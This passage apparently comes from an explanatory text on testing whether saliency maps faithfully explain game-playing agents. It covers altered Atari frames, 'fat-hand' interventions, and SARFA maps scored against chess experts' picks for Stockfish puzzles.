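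The maps may also have been right about the score display, since changing it affected the agent's play. If the network responds to the display regardless of the number shown, a faithful map can highlight it equally in every version. The experiment does show that we can't infer how much changing the display will hurt the agent from how brightly the map highlights it. Some of the harm may have come from unfamiliar input, such as a score that starts at 3,000 and counts down.

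An insertion or deletion test on the altered frames would help distinguish errors in the map from errors in how the reader interprets it. If the map still scores well on those frames but the claim fails, the reader's interpretation is the more likely cause.

Unlike masking, changing the game adds no black patches or noise to the frame, because the game itself draws the altered frame. But one change can alter more than the experimenter intended, which Atrey and colleagues call a "fat-hand" intervention. Moving a ghost in Pac-Man, for example, also changes which corridors are safe, so if the agent then chooses a different move, that doesn't prove it was tracking the ghost's position in the way we supposed.

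### Agreement with chess experts

Researchers can also compare a map with the features that experts consider important. To test SARFA, Puri and colleagues collected 100 chess puzzles with a single correct move each. Three experts rated above 2200 marked the pieces that mattered for the move, and a majority vote decided which pieces went on the final list. SARFA's maps reached an area under the curve of 0.92, which means that a piece on the list has a 92% chance of scoring higher than one that isn't. This curve is different from the ones used in insertion and deletion tests.

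This comparison tests plausibility, or whether a map looks right to someone who knows the game. The experts judged the position and the correct move, not the program's calculations. The program, Stockfish 10, searches possible moves and evaluates the resulting positions with hand-designed rules. A map that copied the experts' list would get a perfect score for any program that played the correct moves. Huber and colleagues make the same objection.

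In chess, a saliency map's agreement with experts may still be some, though weak, evidence that the map is faithful. If a move works only because a knight protects a bishop, removing the knight should change a strong program's evaluation. But this argument depends on a strong program and a puzzle with one clear solution, so it doesn't apply to an Atari agent that plays badly or exploits a quirk of the game.

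A map can also reflect the program's calculations and still be unhelpful. In the earlier puzzle study, players solved 57% of the puzzles with no map. Two other kinds of map lowered this to 41% (maps from the method of Greydanus and colleagues) and 25% (maps that scored the drop in the chosen move's Q-value). Those maps may have confused players by marking pieces that affected Stockfish's evaluation but had no part in the solution.

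A better test of faithfulness would use two programs that choose the same move for different reasons. Faithful saliency maps should differ between the two programs, even though the experts' list would be the same for both.
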